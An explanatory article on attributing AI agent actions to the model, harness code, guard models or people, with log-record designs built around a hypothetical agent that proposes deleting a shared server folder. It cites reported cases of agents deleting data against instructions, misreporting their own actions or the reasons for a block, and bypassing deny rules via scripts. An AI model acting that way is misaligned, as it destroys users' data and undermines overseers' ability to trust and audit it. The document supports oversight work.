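# Recording whether the model, the harness code or a human decided an AI agent's action

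## The parts of an agent system that can stop or change an action

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by reading and editing files, running commands, searching the web or sending messages. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. An agent works through a task in many such steps, often with nobody watching each one. Some actions an agent attempts never happen, and others happen in a changed form. The model may decline to continue, the model provider's filter may cut off its response, a rule in the surrounding software may forbid a command, or a person may reject it. The result can be the same in each case, so finding the cause later depends on what the system recorded.

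### Model, harness and environment

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agent safety, defines an agent system as a triple, S = (M, H, E). M is the model, the trained network that reads a context and produces text and, if it has tools, requests for action. H is the harness, the software around the model that supplies the tools, checks permissions, runs actions and keeps logs. E is the environment, meaning the files, databases or web pages that the actions work on.

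The model, the harness and the environment interact in a loop. At turn t, the harness builds an observation oₜ from the environment's state sₜ and the history. The model takes oₜ as input and produces text, and sometimes an action request aₜ. The harness parses and checks aₜ and runs it if the rules permit, which may move the environment to a new state sₜ₊₁. The next observation starts the loop again. In this scheme, the model can affect the environment only through requests that the harness runs.

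*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines an agent's harness by four features: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a tool interface; control over what enters and leaves the model's context; and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. All four must operate while the task runs. An "evaluation harness" doesn't meet this requirement because, according to the paper, it operates after the task.

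The benchmark's results show how much the harness matters. Bisconti and colleagues ran 157 chains of office requests, most of which begin harmlessly and later ask for a risky edit. They counted a failure only when a file ended up in an unsafe state specified in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 20.5% of cases under the benchmark's own minimal harness and 24.4% under Claude Code, a small difference. GPT-5.3's failure rate fell to 3.8% under a harness based on OpenAI's Codex, but that harness also suppressed harmless work, so the low rate is poor evidence that the model is cautious.

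A model requests an action through a tool call, which gives the name of a tand its arguments in a fixed structure that the harness can parse. The transcript consists of the messages, tool calls and tool results that the model sees or produces. An event log is a separate set of records that the harness or another system writes about what happened. The transcript is weak evidence of who decided an action, because much of what determines whether an action is allowed, changed or stopped happens outside it.

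### An archive folder that nobody deleted

The running example is an invented case in which an operator tells an agent to free disk space on a company's file server. The agent lists the largest folders and finds `/srv/shared/archive`, which holds old project files from three departments. Its next step would be to run `rm -rf /srv/shared/archive`, a Unix command that deletes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, but the folder is still there the next morning.

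Bisconti and colleagues list press and user reports of several real cases that ended worse. In one, a coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze.

### The path of one action

Products run their checks in different orders. Claude Code's documentation describes its order in enough detail to trace the disk-space command through the checks from start to end.

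A deny rule, a setting that forbids certain calls, can rule out an action before the model reads the task. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, as of 25 November 2026, a deny rule that names a whole tool, such as the Bash shell, removes that tool from the model's context. A narrower rule against `rm` commands leaves the shell available and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them. Under the first kind of rule, the agent in the example could not have proposed the command.

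If the shell is available, the model either issues the tool call or declines, perhaps with a message that the folder looks shared and somebody should confirm. Instructions in a prompt can influence only what the model tries, whereas permission rules are, in the guide's words, "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Bisconti and colleagues cite a researcher at Meta who reported that an agent began deleting her inbox even though she had told it to wait for approval. Such an instruction depends on the model following it unless a rule in the harness also enforces it.

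The provider, the company that runs the model, can then block the response. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as of 24 November 2026, several Claude models come with safety classifiers that can decline a request before or during the model's output. A developer can also have the provider pass a declined request to another model, in which case the tool call comes from a different model than the one first requested. A provider filter is an unlikely cause in the disk-space case, since its named categories cover harms such as cyber harm and biological harm. But Anthropic warns that benign security work can trigger the filter, so an archive full of old malware samples might be enough.

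A complete tool call now reaches the harness. Anthropic's guide to permissions in the Agent SDK, its toolkit for building agents on Claude Code, gives six steps as of 24 November 2026:

1. Hooks run. A hook is custom code that the harness runs at a fixed point, here just before the tool call.
2. Deny rules apply, even if a hook has answered "allow".
3. Ask rules send matching calls to the last step for confirmation.
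4. The permission mode, a general setting for the session, approves some calls and passes others on.
5. Allow rules approve matching calls.
6. A callback, a function that the developer writes, handles whatever remains. It may put the question to a person.

Any of these steps can decide whether a call runs, and the later steps may then be skipped. If an allow rule approves a call, the call does not reach the callback, so a safety check placed only in the callback will not run on it.

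Anthropic's reference for hooks, as of 7 November 2026, describes a script that checks each shell command and denies those containing `rm -rf`. The harness then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. This script would have prevented the deletion of the archive. If the script doesn't deny a command, it returns no decision, which doesn't count as approval, and the call goes on to the remaining steps. A hook can also rewrite the arguments before the tool runs. For example, it could narrow the command to `/srv/shared/archive/cache`, so that only the cache is deleted and the rest of the archive folder remains.

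At the permission-mode step, a second model may review the action. In Claude Code's auto mode, this guard model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions that neither a rule nor a built-in exemption has already settled. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, as of 24 November 2026, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions from version 2.1.283 on. By default it blocks, among other things, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, a description that fits the archive. The guard model may have less information than the model it reviews. When Claude Code itself sends the review request, it strips out tool results, so the guard model would receive the operator's instruction and the proposed command, but not the listing that showed whose files these were. In the server-run version of the review, Claude Code denies an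 action if no verdict arrives, for instance because the check timed out, so the folder would survive even though no model had decided to block the action.

A person may make the final decision on an action. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, it shows the command and offers answers including "Yes", "No" and a "Yes" that also covers similar commands in future. If the person chooses the last answer, the harness saves this standing approval as a rule and uses it to approve similar commands in later sessions without anyone reviewing them. In `dontAsk` mode, which is meant for unattended runs, the harness automatically denies calls that would otherwise have prompted a person.

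An approved command can still fail. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) separates permissions, which determine what an agent may do without asking, from sandboxing, which sets the boundary that the system enforces on whatever runs. Either can block an action independently of the other. A sandbox may stop a deletion that every rule allowed, or the deletion may fail because the disk is read-only. The harness passes the error message or report of success to the model as the tool result, and the model uses it to choose its next step.

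### Proposal, decision, effect

An action's path has three stages: the model's proposal, the decision by the checks, and the effect in the world. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) recorded each stage separately in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*. They asked whether trimming the written instructions for agents that control devices such as home cameras also removes safety conditions, for example that all residents must consent before a camera streams. For the proposal, they logged whether the model had produced a valid request, a refusal or unusable syntax. For the decision, they logged whether a check in front of the tool accepted the request, and why. To record the effect, they used an independent observer process that read the state of the world without relying on the tool's own report.

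With trimmed instructions and no check, the model GPT-5.6-sol caused 43 unauthorised effects in 108 trials where permission was missing. With the check in place, neither it nor the other three models caused any. But GPT-5.6-sol also completed too few of the permitted tasks to pass the study's usefulness test, a failure that a count of unauthorised effects would not reveal. The authors trace this failure to the proposal stage, before the check, so loosening the check would not have addressed the cause.

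Most of these trials ran in a simulated world where every protected action had to pass through one checkpoint, but an agent with a shell has more routes. Anthropic's SDK guide says that a script run by the agent can write to a folder even when a deny rule protects that folder from the agent's own file tools. Zhan and colleagues point out that a safe run and an unnoticed bypass can't be distinguished from a log of the normal route. Detecting such a write therefore requires checking the folder itself. An agent's report of success also has to be checked against the actual result. Anthropic's engineering article on evaluations gives the example of an agent that announces it has booked a flight, where the real outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

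A *refusal* is the model's choice not to propose or continue an action. A *block* is a decision made outside the model to stop an action the model proposed. An *alteration* changes the content of the action before it runs. In a *technical failure*, something broke and nobody judged the action unacceptable. *Inability* means the model could never have taken the action, either because it lacked the skill to use the tool or because someone had removed the tool. The *decider* is the component or person that decided whether the action ran, and in what form.

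For the archive folder, at least nine histories lead to the same morning:

| What happened | Proposal | Decision | Effect | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model declined | Refusal | None needed | None | The model |
| A provider filter stopped the response | Absent or incomplete | Stop at the provider | None | The provider filter |
| A deny rule matched | Deletion | Block | None | Harness code, under a rule that somebody wrote |
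| The guard model objected | Deletion | Block | None | The guard model |
| A person said no | Deletion | Block | None | That person |
| A hook narrowed the command | Deletion | Alteration | A smaller deletion | The hook |
| The approval prompt crashed | Deletion | No answer, so the call did not run | None | Nobody (technical failure) |
| The command failed | Deletion | Approval | An error, perhaps after some files had gone | Whoever approved it, but the failure saved the folder |
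| The agent had no shell | None possible | An earlier one, in the configuration | None | Whoever removed the tool (inability) |

The crashed prompt row is debatable. The folder survived because someone chose to have the harness hold back a call when no answer comes, but nobody considered this particular deletion. The failed command is the alarming case because every safeguard that checked the deletion allowed it. A single session can also include several of these outcomes. After a block, the model may give up, or it may propose a smaller action that a person then rejects, so a record of the whole session needs an entry for each action.

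A developer, an evaluator and an investigator would each use the answer differently. The developer wants to know what to fix: a deny rule that matched too much needs an edit, a crashed prompt needs a bug fix, and an overcautious model needs different instructions. An evaluator scoring the model's safety should credit it only for the first history, since in six of the nine it issued the command to delete. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmarks which report only pass or fail can hide dangerous actions of this kind. An investigator assigning responsibility, perhaps because part of the archive did disappear, will look for the person who approved the command or wrote the rule that allowed it, and will treat a deletion prevented only by a disk error as a near miss.

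## Why a transcript alone does not show who decided

The decision about a proposed action comes between two entries in the transcript, the model's tool call and the harness's tool result. If something blocked the call, the result is often just a short message saying so. A reader with only the transcript must infer from that message who made the decision.

### Denials that look alike

The sample code for the approval callback in Anthropic's Agent SDK documentation, as of 31 May 2026, prints the proposed command and the prompt "Allow this action? (y/n)". If the person types "y", the tool runs. If the person types anything else, including "yes", the code denies the action and returns the message "User denied this action" to the model.

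The message is an ordinary string that the application's developer chose. If a developer later replaced the question with an automatic rule but left the string unchanged, the transcript would wrongly indicate that a human had decided.

Other tools also use the same channel whether a person or code made the decision. In ellmer, an R package for using language models, a single function rejects a tool call by raising an error. The example in tidyverse's *tool reject*, an undated reference page, asks the user first, but code can call the same function without asking anyone.

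Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sends the model an explanation with each rejection. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, as of 24 November 2026, a person, custom code or another model can reject a call. Inspect also rejects any call that no approval policy covers, and any call whose display code crashes before a reviewer sees it, so a rejection caused by a software fault can look like a reviewer's decision. The built-in automatic approver attaches the explanation "Automatic decision.", which helps identify the decider. But whoever writes a custom approver also writes its explanations, and they don't have to say who decided.

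Guard models have made it riskier to assume that a person was involved. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans run in auto mode, which uses a guard model, from 14 August 2026 unless the user has chosen another default. An investigator who reads "denied" in a session from that September needs to know which mode was on before concluding that a person denied the action.

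A log written inside the approval callback would miss some denials, because Anthropic's deny rules and `dontAsk` mode stop calls before they reach the callback. The generic message in the transcript may be the only record the application keeps of those denials.

A message's role doesn't reliably show who wrote it either. In a 2025 log of Claude Code traffic on mariozechner.at, a developer's website, the words "Request interrupted by user for tool use" appear as a user message. The harness presumably wrote them rather than the user, since the next user message is an ordinary complaint about empty files.

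Alterations can be harder to spot than denials because the transcript may contain no message about them. When an approver in Inspect changes the arguments of a call, the tool runs the changed call, but the recorded model output still shows the one the model proposed. In the file server example, the model's output would contain `rm -rf /srv/shared/archive` and the next entry would report success, although the tool had deleted only the cache inside the folder. Inspect stores the changed call in a separate approval event, and a reader without that event would conclude that the archive is gone.

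### Proposals that the agent's transcript never contained

The transcript may not include a blocked proposal at all. Inspect can evaluate agents that run their own tool loop, such as Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming agent, by passing them the model's responses through a bridge. Since Inspect doesn't run these agents' tools, it applies its approval policy to each response before passing it on.

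If an approver rejects a call, Inspect sends the rejection to the model and prompts it to generate again. The agent receives only the replacement.

Suppose the disk-space agent's model proposes deleting the archive, a reviewer rejects the call, and the model's second response asks the operator whether anyone still needs the folder. The agent's own transcript shows the folder listing followed immediately by a sensible question. An evaluator who scored that transcript would credit the model with caution that came from the reviewer. Inspect's log contains the rejection, so the evaluator needs that log as well as the transcript.

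Inspect's log of bridged agents has its own traps, which UK AISI documents:

- A rejection discards every tool call in the same response, including harmless ones. Inspect tells the model which call caused the problem so that it can propose the others again.
- Inspect checks calls in order and stops at the first rejection. If the model proposed a folder listing and then the deletion in one response, the log may contain an approval for a listing that never ran. An approval here means only that Inspect permitted the call.
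- Approvals by the automatic approver don't appear at all.
- Three rejected responses in a row end the run. A run that stops early may therefore look as if the agent gave up.

When a model runs a script, its messages may also lack a separate request for each action the script takes. In the code mode of Codex CLI, the model proposes a single call that runs a script, which may call other tools on the host machine. Inspect's policies review the call that starts the script but none of the calls the script makes.

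*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The surviving record contains both actions, but it omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a revised version. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the email was ordinary or a second attempt to get around the policy. The paper treats this as a general limit, since a single missing field can make a question undecidable however many events the log holds. It also points out that when a step is missing from the record, either it didn't happen or nobody recorded it.

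### Summaries of long conversations

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses often replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The summary has to keep what the agent needs to finish its task, which usually doesn't include the source of a denial. The only record of a failed deletion in the agent's context might then be the sentence "Could not remove the archive, continuing with old logs." The cause could have been a deny rule, a person's refusal or a read-only disk.

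Multi-agent systems summarise even short conversations, because a coordinating agent often receives only a worker's conclusions. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agent systems, warns that reducing a worker's output to "the agent decided X" removes the information that separates a delegated decision from an autonomous one. It proposes attaching attribution data to every entry to show who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent ran it and under what authority. The coordinator's trace must then include the worker's full data, not just the summary.

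Tools for analysing transcripts may add their own summaries. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, give the analysing model one segment of a long run in full and summaries of the rest. They also use a model to shorten oversized entries and instruct it to keep facts, their origin and the status of actions. This is a sensible precaution, but it cannot recover who decided an action if that was missing from the original entry.

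### The model's explanation is testimony

An investigator could also ask the agent why it left the archive alone. The agent would answer from its context, and the model would fill in any gaps. If the tool result reads "User denied this action", the agent will probably report that the user refused, which is correct only if the developer's string is accurate. If Inspect hid the rejected call from the agent's transcript, the agent would answer from a history that contains no rejection.

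Agents also make false statements about things they could have checked. In the Replit case, user Jason Lemkin reported in July 2025 that the agent had told him a rollback could not restore the deleted database. He tried the rollback and it worked.

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce systematically tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 for false claims about its own actions. The model had no tool for running code, but it frequently claimed to have run Python code and often defended the claim when a user questioned it. A harness log would have exposed these claims because it would contain no matching tool calls.

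False or incomplete reasons are harder to catch than false actions. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without hints to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint an average of 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In most of these cases, the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

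These models date from early 2025, and current ones may do better or worse. The hint experiment used exam-style questions, and neither study measured false claims about approvals, so the figures don't give an error rate for an agent explaining why it stopped. They show that a fluent, specific explanation can be wrong about what the model did or leave out some of the reasons. An agent that stops because the harness blocked it might likewise write that it stopped out of concern for other people's files.

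### One transcript with three histories

In a short example transcript from the file server, the operator asks the agent to free disk space. The agent lists the largest folders and requests `rm -rf /srv/shared/archive`. The tool result reads "This action was not permitted." The agent then compresses some old log files and ends with the message "I left the archive in place because other departments may still need it."

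At least three histories fit every word of it:

| Who stopped the deletion | What happened outside the transcript | Record that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | A hook found `rm -rf` in the command and denied the call | The hook's log, with the rule that matched |
| A guard model | It judged the deletion irreversible and returned a denial | The request to the guard model and its verdict |
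| A person | The operator read the prompt and chose "No" | The approval prompt's log, with the time and the account that answered |

The agent's closing message is the same in all three histories, and it suggests a fourth, in which the model chose not to attempt the deletion. The tool call rules that out because it shows that the model proposed the deletion. If the harness had also withheld the blocked call, as Inspect does with bridged agents, the transcript would fit a refusal as well. A reader would then need Inspect's approval event to tell whether the model refused or its call was rejected.

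A missing log entry is weaker evidence than a recorded one. If the approval log has nothing for that minute, nobody may have seen a prompt, or the logging may have failed. A matching entry in the hook's log would settle which of these happened.

### Working out the cause afterwards

If nobody kept those outside records, an investigator might give the transcript to another model and ask what went wrong. Researchers call a version of this task automated failure attribution. Usually, a team of agents has given a wrong answer, and a judge, typically a language model, must name the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive mistake.

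Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task of finding which agent made the decisive mistake in a failed run, and at which step. They also built a benchmark for it, Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An agent's mistaken action is decisive if the run would have succeeded had that action been replaced with a correct one and the later steps followed from it. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

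Applying this definition was slow even for experts. Three annotators each spent 23 to 31 hours on it and marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain.

The researchers then tested three ways of having a model judge which agent made the mistake and at which step. The model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly pick the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

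Newer models and methods do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on Who&When with a plain prompt. Deng and colleagues built a more elaborate procedure that maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, traces how a suspicious step affected later ones, and then asks a model to choose the decisive error.

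Who&When contains what agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its cases from such logs. They collected 220 new failures with complete inputs, tool records and configuration, then measured the effect of removing parts of this information.

| Source | Material and method | Correct agent | Correct step |
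|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short runs, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long runs, Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | New failures, complete traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
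| Chen and colleagues | The same failures, without inputs and metadata | 54% | 17% |

These rows aren't a ranking, since the runs and conditions differ. The percentages for long runs in Zheng and colleagues' study are also consistent with a test set of only 28 transcripts, in which one case changes the score by 3.6 points. Still, the step is consistently harder to identify than the agent. The agent score also overstates how well the judge understands a run, because a typical long run has five or six agents and the judge can name the right one while misunderstanding what happened. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a case in which GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of long runs but the right step in only 6.9%.

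Some of the difficulty lies in eliciting the answer from the judge. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activations of seven small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the decisive step in 47.6% of short runs, whereas prompting the same model found it in at most 14.3%. The probes had to be trained on labelled examples, and they require access to a model's internals, which an outside investigator often lacks.

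Some scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Its builders inserted a controlled error into a successful run and kept the run if it then failed. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs. On 300 of the benchmark's text runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the right agent in 85.4% of the multi-agent cases and the right step in 80.3% of all cases.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give a reason to discount scores of this sort. They trained a simple word-based classifier that reads one step at a time and cannot compare steps. In the runs of one agent system in Who&When Pro, it found the inserted error every time, while three general-purpose models used as judges found it 56% to 59% of the time. The inserted errors can evidently be detected from their wording.

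Xu and Gao trained judges on the benchmark's labels. These judges scored almost perfectly, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. The untrained judges lost at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues didn't train their judge on the labels, so this weakness may not affect their result.

Naturally occurring failures are closer than inserted errors to what an investigator faces, and the ranking of methods can reverse between the two. In another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, a word-based classifier beat GPT-4.1 on inserted errors by 65.7% to 48.1%, but GPT-4.1 beat the classifier on natural failures by 54.5% to 20.0%.

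The answer also depends on how responsibility is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, fails to catch it. Who&When assigns the failure to the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, which here is the first agent's. Chen and colleagues assign it to the checker, because the run could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Anyone who uses an automated verdict to assign blame needs to know which rule the judge applied.

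Transcripts sometimes lose their speakers' names, for instance when somebody pastes the text into a report. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this by removing the agents' names from Who&When transcripts. The three standard judging methods then named the correct agent 0% to 4.2% of the time, down from 35% to 54%.

Implicit execution tracing can show which agent wrote each part of a text, but it has to be in place before the text is generated. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities with which its model chooses words. An auditor with a register of the keys slides a window along the finished text, calculates which agent's key fits each stretch best, and marks a boundary where the best fit changes.

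With the names removed, this raised agent accuracy from almost zero to between 21.5% and 24.5%, depending on the judging method, so roughly three in four verdicts were still wrong. Step accuracy stayed below 15%. The method needs every agent's cooperation, heavy rewriting degrades the signal, and the researchers didn't test it against anyone trying to remove or forge the signal.

Failure attribution and execution tracing are used to identify which agent acted or wrote a passage. Who decided whether an action ran is a related but different question. The archive case has only one agent, so identifying it is trivial. The possible deciders are a hook, a guard model and a person, and a judge that must pick an agent from the transcript can't pick any of them. Tracing has the same limitation, because a deny rule produces no model text that could carry a signal.

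The benchmarks also filter out many cases of outside interference. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), researchers collected 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that it is sometimes wrong to blame the agent, and that a permission mismatch can make a correct action look defective. It recommends repeating the same action with a different agent, harness or environment to see whether the action still fails. According to the paper, the verdict should be left unresolved if the evidence can't separate the plausible causes, and polling several automated judges doesn't fix the problem.

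Such a rerun on a copy of the server could show that the current rules block the archive's deletion, but not that the same rules were in force that night or that nobody had answered a prompt.

### What a transcript can still establish

A transcript is good evidence of what the model proposed, unless the harness left the proposal out. The tool call contains the exact command and arguments the model wrote. In all three histories above, the model proposed deleting a shared folder, regardless of who or what stopped the deletion.

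The transcript also records what the model had read when it made the proposal. When Chen and colleagues removed only these inputs from their complete traces, the judge's accuracy fell from 66% to 56% for the agent and from 30% to 19% for the step. In the file server case, the inputs would show whether the folder listing included the owners' names. If it did, the model overlooked them. Otherwise, the developer should look first at the tool that produced the listing.

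The agent's stated reasoning is useful evidence, but like a witness statement, it needs to be checked. If the agent wrote "these look like old backups" just before requesting the deletion, a developer has a specific mistake to investigate and can check it against the files. Xu and Gao found that deleting the agents' reasoning from one set of runs cut the three untrained judges' accuracy by 42 to 46 points, although errors inserted through the reasoning probably exaggerate the effect.

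## Designing a record of each decision

The three histories of the archive folder differ only in what happened between the tool call and the tool result, so the harness has to write its record at that point. Few harnesses do so in any detail. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found no trail of security events in 40% of the projects it examined. Another 20% kept structured records of actions and actors, and 5% kept logs designed to make changes detectable.

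### Writing the record where the decision takes effect

The component that enforces a decision should write the record, because the agent's own later account of the decision is unreliable. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a layer of checks for agents that work across organisations, and includes a run that shows the problem. One organisation's agent asked another's to mark a student as graduated. The second agent called its database tool, and ATI refused the write because the request had started outside the organisation. The agent then replied that it had no authority to change data from other organisations. But the student's record belonged to its own organisation, and the model had just tried to change it. A log based on that reply would wrongly show that the model had declined the request, and would give the wrong reason for the refusal.

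ATI's log may also have no entry for this write, since the figures describe a log of each allowed action, although the text describes a log of every checked action.

A procedure that avoids both problems has four steps:

1. When a tool call arrives, the harness gives it an identifier and writes a proposal entry with the exact arguments, before any check runs.
2. Each time a hook, guard model or person answers, the harness writes a decision entry with the same identifier.
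3. When the tool finishes or fails, the component that ran it writes an effect entry, again with that identifier.
4. A reader joins the entries by the identifier to follow one action from start to end.

If the harness issues identifiers in an unbroken sequence, a missing number shows that a proposal was lost. A second attempt after a block gets a new identifier and a link to the first. An altered call keeps its identifier because it is still the same proposal. Inspect enforces this for the tools it runs itself. According to UK AISI's documentation as of 24 November 2026, if an approver returns a changed call with a different identifier, the run of the current test case fails with an error.

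*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a single record per action instead. Its eight fields cover the proposed action, the policy verdict, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the information the agent used, the software versions and who delegated the task. A single record is easy to search, but the harness can't complete it until the action ends, and a crash before then could lose all of it. With separate entries, the proposal and decision survive the crash, and a missing effect entry shows that somebody must check the disk. A program can still combine the entries into one record afterwards.

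### Permission and execution

An approved action may not have run. When Inspect runs a tool itself, it writes a tool event containing the arguments it used, but for bridged agents, according to UK AISI, the log contains only the approval. If such a log shows only that deleting the archive folder was approved, an investigator has to check whether the folder still exists.

Even when Inspect runs the tool, the recorded answer can differ from what happened. If an approver answers "modify" but doesn't supply a modified call, Inspect treats the answer as a rejection, but its approval event still records "modify". If an approver edits the original call directly and then approves it, the call doesn't run. The record therefore needs one field for the decider's answer and another for what the harness did with it.

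A further check may stop an action after the tool has started. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a defence that intercepts a running tool's requests to the operating system, such as a request to change a file. Denied requests fail with an ordinary permission error, so an `rm` command could print the same error whether AgentBouncer stopped it or the folder's owner had write-protected the folder. The effect entry should therefore have separate values for "blocked" and "failed", and the harness should choose between them using AgentBouncer's own report of its denials.

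### The fields of a decision entry

| Field | Content | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal identifier | The number from the proposal entry | Joins the decision to what the model asked for and what happened |
| Decider type | Provider filter, code, guard model, person or none | Separates denials that look the same in the transcript |
| Decider identity | The hook's name, the guard model's version or the person's account | Shows what to repair or whom to ask |
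| Decision | Approved, altered, rejected, escalated, ended the run, failed, timed out or unknown | Keeps a judgement apart from a breakdown |
| Harness action | Ran the call, stopped it or passed it on | Exposes cases where the harness didn't follow the answer |
| Rule and version | The rule applied and its edition | Allows a reader to find the text in force that day |
| Reason code | A fixed label such as `SHARED_PATH` | Allows exact searches and counts |
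| Arguments before and after | The call as the decider received it and as it left | Makes alterations visible |
| Times | When the harness asked and when the answer came | Orders overlapping calls and shows delays |
| Next decider | Whoever received an escalated call | Reveals a break in the chain |

When the model refuses, it produces no tool call, so the record needs a separate entry for the refusal. The record also needs values specific to filters, to code and to people.

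Free text alone is a poor substitute for the reason code and the named fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an attack in a synthetic log and searched for the one policy check that mattered. A text search returned 79 matches, including the correct one, while a search on the named field returned only the correct one. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the researchers designed both the attack and the searches and compared their format with plain logs rather than a mature logging product.

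A tool call's arguments can exist in more than two versions. Inspect converts them to the types the tool expects, and may fill in default values, before an approver sees them. Its logs can therefore hold the call as the model wrote it, as the approver saw it, as the approver changed it and as it ran. If a record had only one "arguments" field, an investigator could not tell which version it contained.

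The last three decision values cover cases where nobody reached a decision or the record of it is lost. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that checks tool calls and holds risky ones for a human reviewer for up to five minutes. If nobody answers in that time, "timed out" is the correct value, because "rejected" would imply that a reviewer had made a judgement. "Failed" covers a decider that broke, as when Inspect rejects a call because its display code crashed. "Unknown" is for an answer that the harness can't recover, perhaps because it restarted while waiting. Without this value, a programmer has to enter a default, which readers will mistake for a decision.

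Some proposals never reach a decider. For example, Inspect fails a call with invalid arguments before it reaches any approver. The harness can record such a call as "failed" with the decider type "none".

### A complete record for the archive folder

In one version of the disk-space case, three deciders handle the proposed deletion. A hook narrows the command to the cache folder, a guard model passes the narrowed command to a person because deletion is irreversible, and the person approves it. The harness would write:

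```
PROPOSAL
proposal_id:       p-0412
time:              2026-10-05 18:40:02
agent, session:    file-server agent, s-88
tool:              shell
arguments:         rm -rf /srv/shared/archive

DECISION 1
proposal_id:       p-0412
decider_type:      code
decider_id:        hook narrow-delete
decision:          altered
harness_action:    passed on with new arguments
rule, version:     shared-folders, 14
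reason_code:       SHARED_PATH
arguments_before:  rm -rf /srv/shared/archive
arguments_after:   rm -rf /srv/shared/archive/cache
asked, answered:   18:40:02, 18:40:02
next_decider:      guard model

DECISION 2
proposal_id:       p-0412
decider_type:      guard model
decider_id:        reviewer-model, build 3
decision:          escalated
harness_action:    passed on
rule, version:     irreversible-deletion, 6
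reason_code:       CANNOT_UNDO
arguments_before:  rm -rf /srv/shared/archive/cache
arguments_after:   unchanged
asked, answered:   18:40:02, 18:40:04
next_decider:      person

DECISION 3
proposal_id:       p-0412
decider_type:      person
decider_id:        account op-17
decision:          approved
harness_action:    ran the call
rule, version:     ask-before-deletion, 2
reason_code:       REVIEWER_SAID_YES
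arguments_before:  rm -rf /srv/shared/archive/cache
arguments_after:   unchanged
asked, answered:   18:40:04, 18:41:31
next_decider:      none
final_decider:     account op-17
contributors:      hook narrow-delete (altered)
                   guard model (escalated)

EFFECT
proposal_id:       p-0412
time:              18:41:33
arguments_run:     rm -rf /srv/shared/archive/cache
status:            completed
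observed:          cache gone, rest of archive present
observer:          file-system check outside the agent
```

The person made the final decision, which was whether to run the command. The hook had already rewritten the command, which is why the archive survived. A log with a single "decider" field would contain only "person, approved", which a reader could mistake for permission to delete the whole folder, even though the person may never have seen the original command.

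Keeping the contributors in the record also helps if the cache turns out to contain something valuable. The operator approved its deletion, but whoever wrote the hook's rule chose the target. The guard model referred the deletion to a human, so this case is no reason for a developer to make it stricter.

Inspect supports such chains through its "escalate" answer, which passes a call to the next approver in the policy. The logs of bridged agents omit the automatic approver's approvals, so UK AISI recommends a different approver to anyone who wants a record of every decision.

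### What an auditor must be able to establish

*Auditable Agents*, the 2026 paper by Nian and colleagues that includes the blocked email example, offers a way to judge whether a record is sufficient. It defines accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system followed its rules and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this.

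The paper writes an auditor's verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each part depends on one of five dimensions:

| Part of the verdict | Dimension | Question for the archive case |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | What command did the model propose, and what ran? |
| c, its context | Lifecycle coverage | Did blocks, retries or approvals come before it? |
| ν, comply or violate | Policy checkability | Did the deletion follow the company's rules? |
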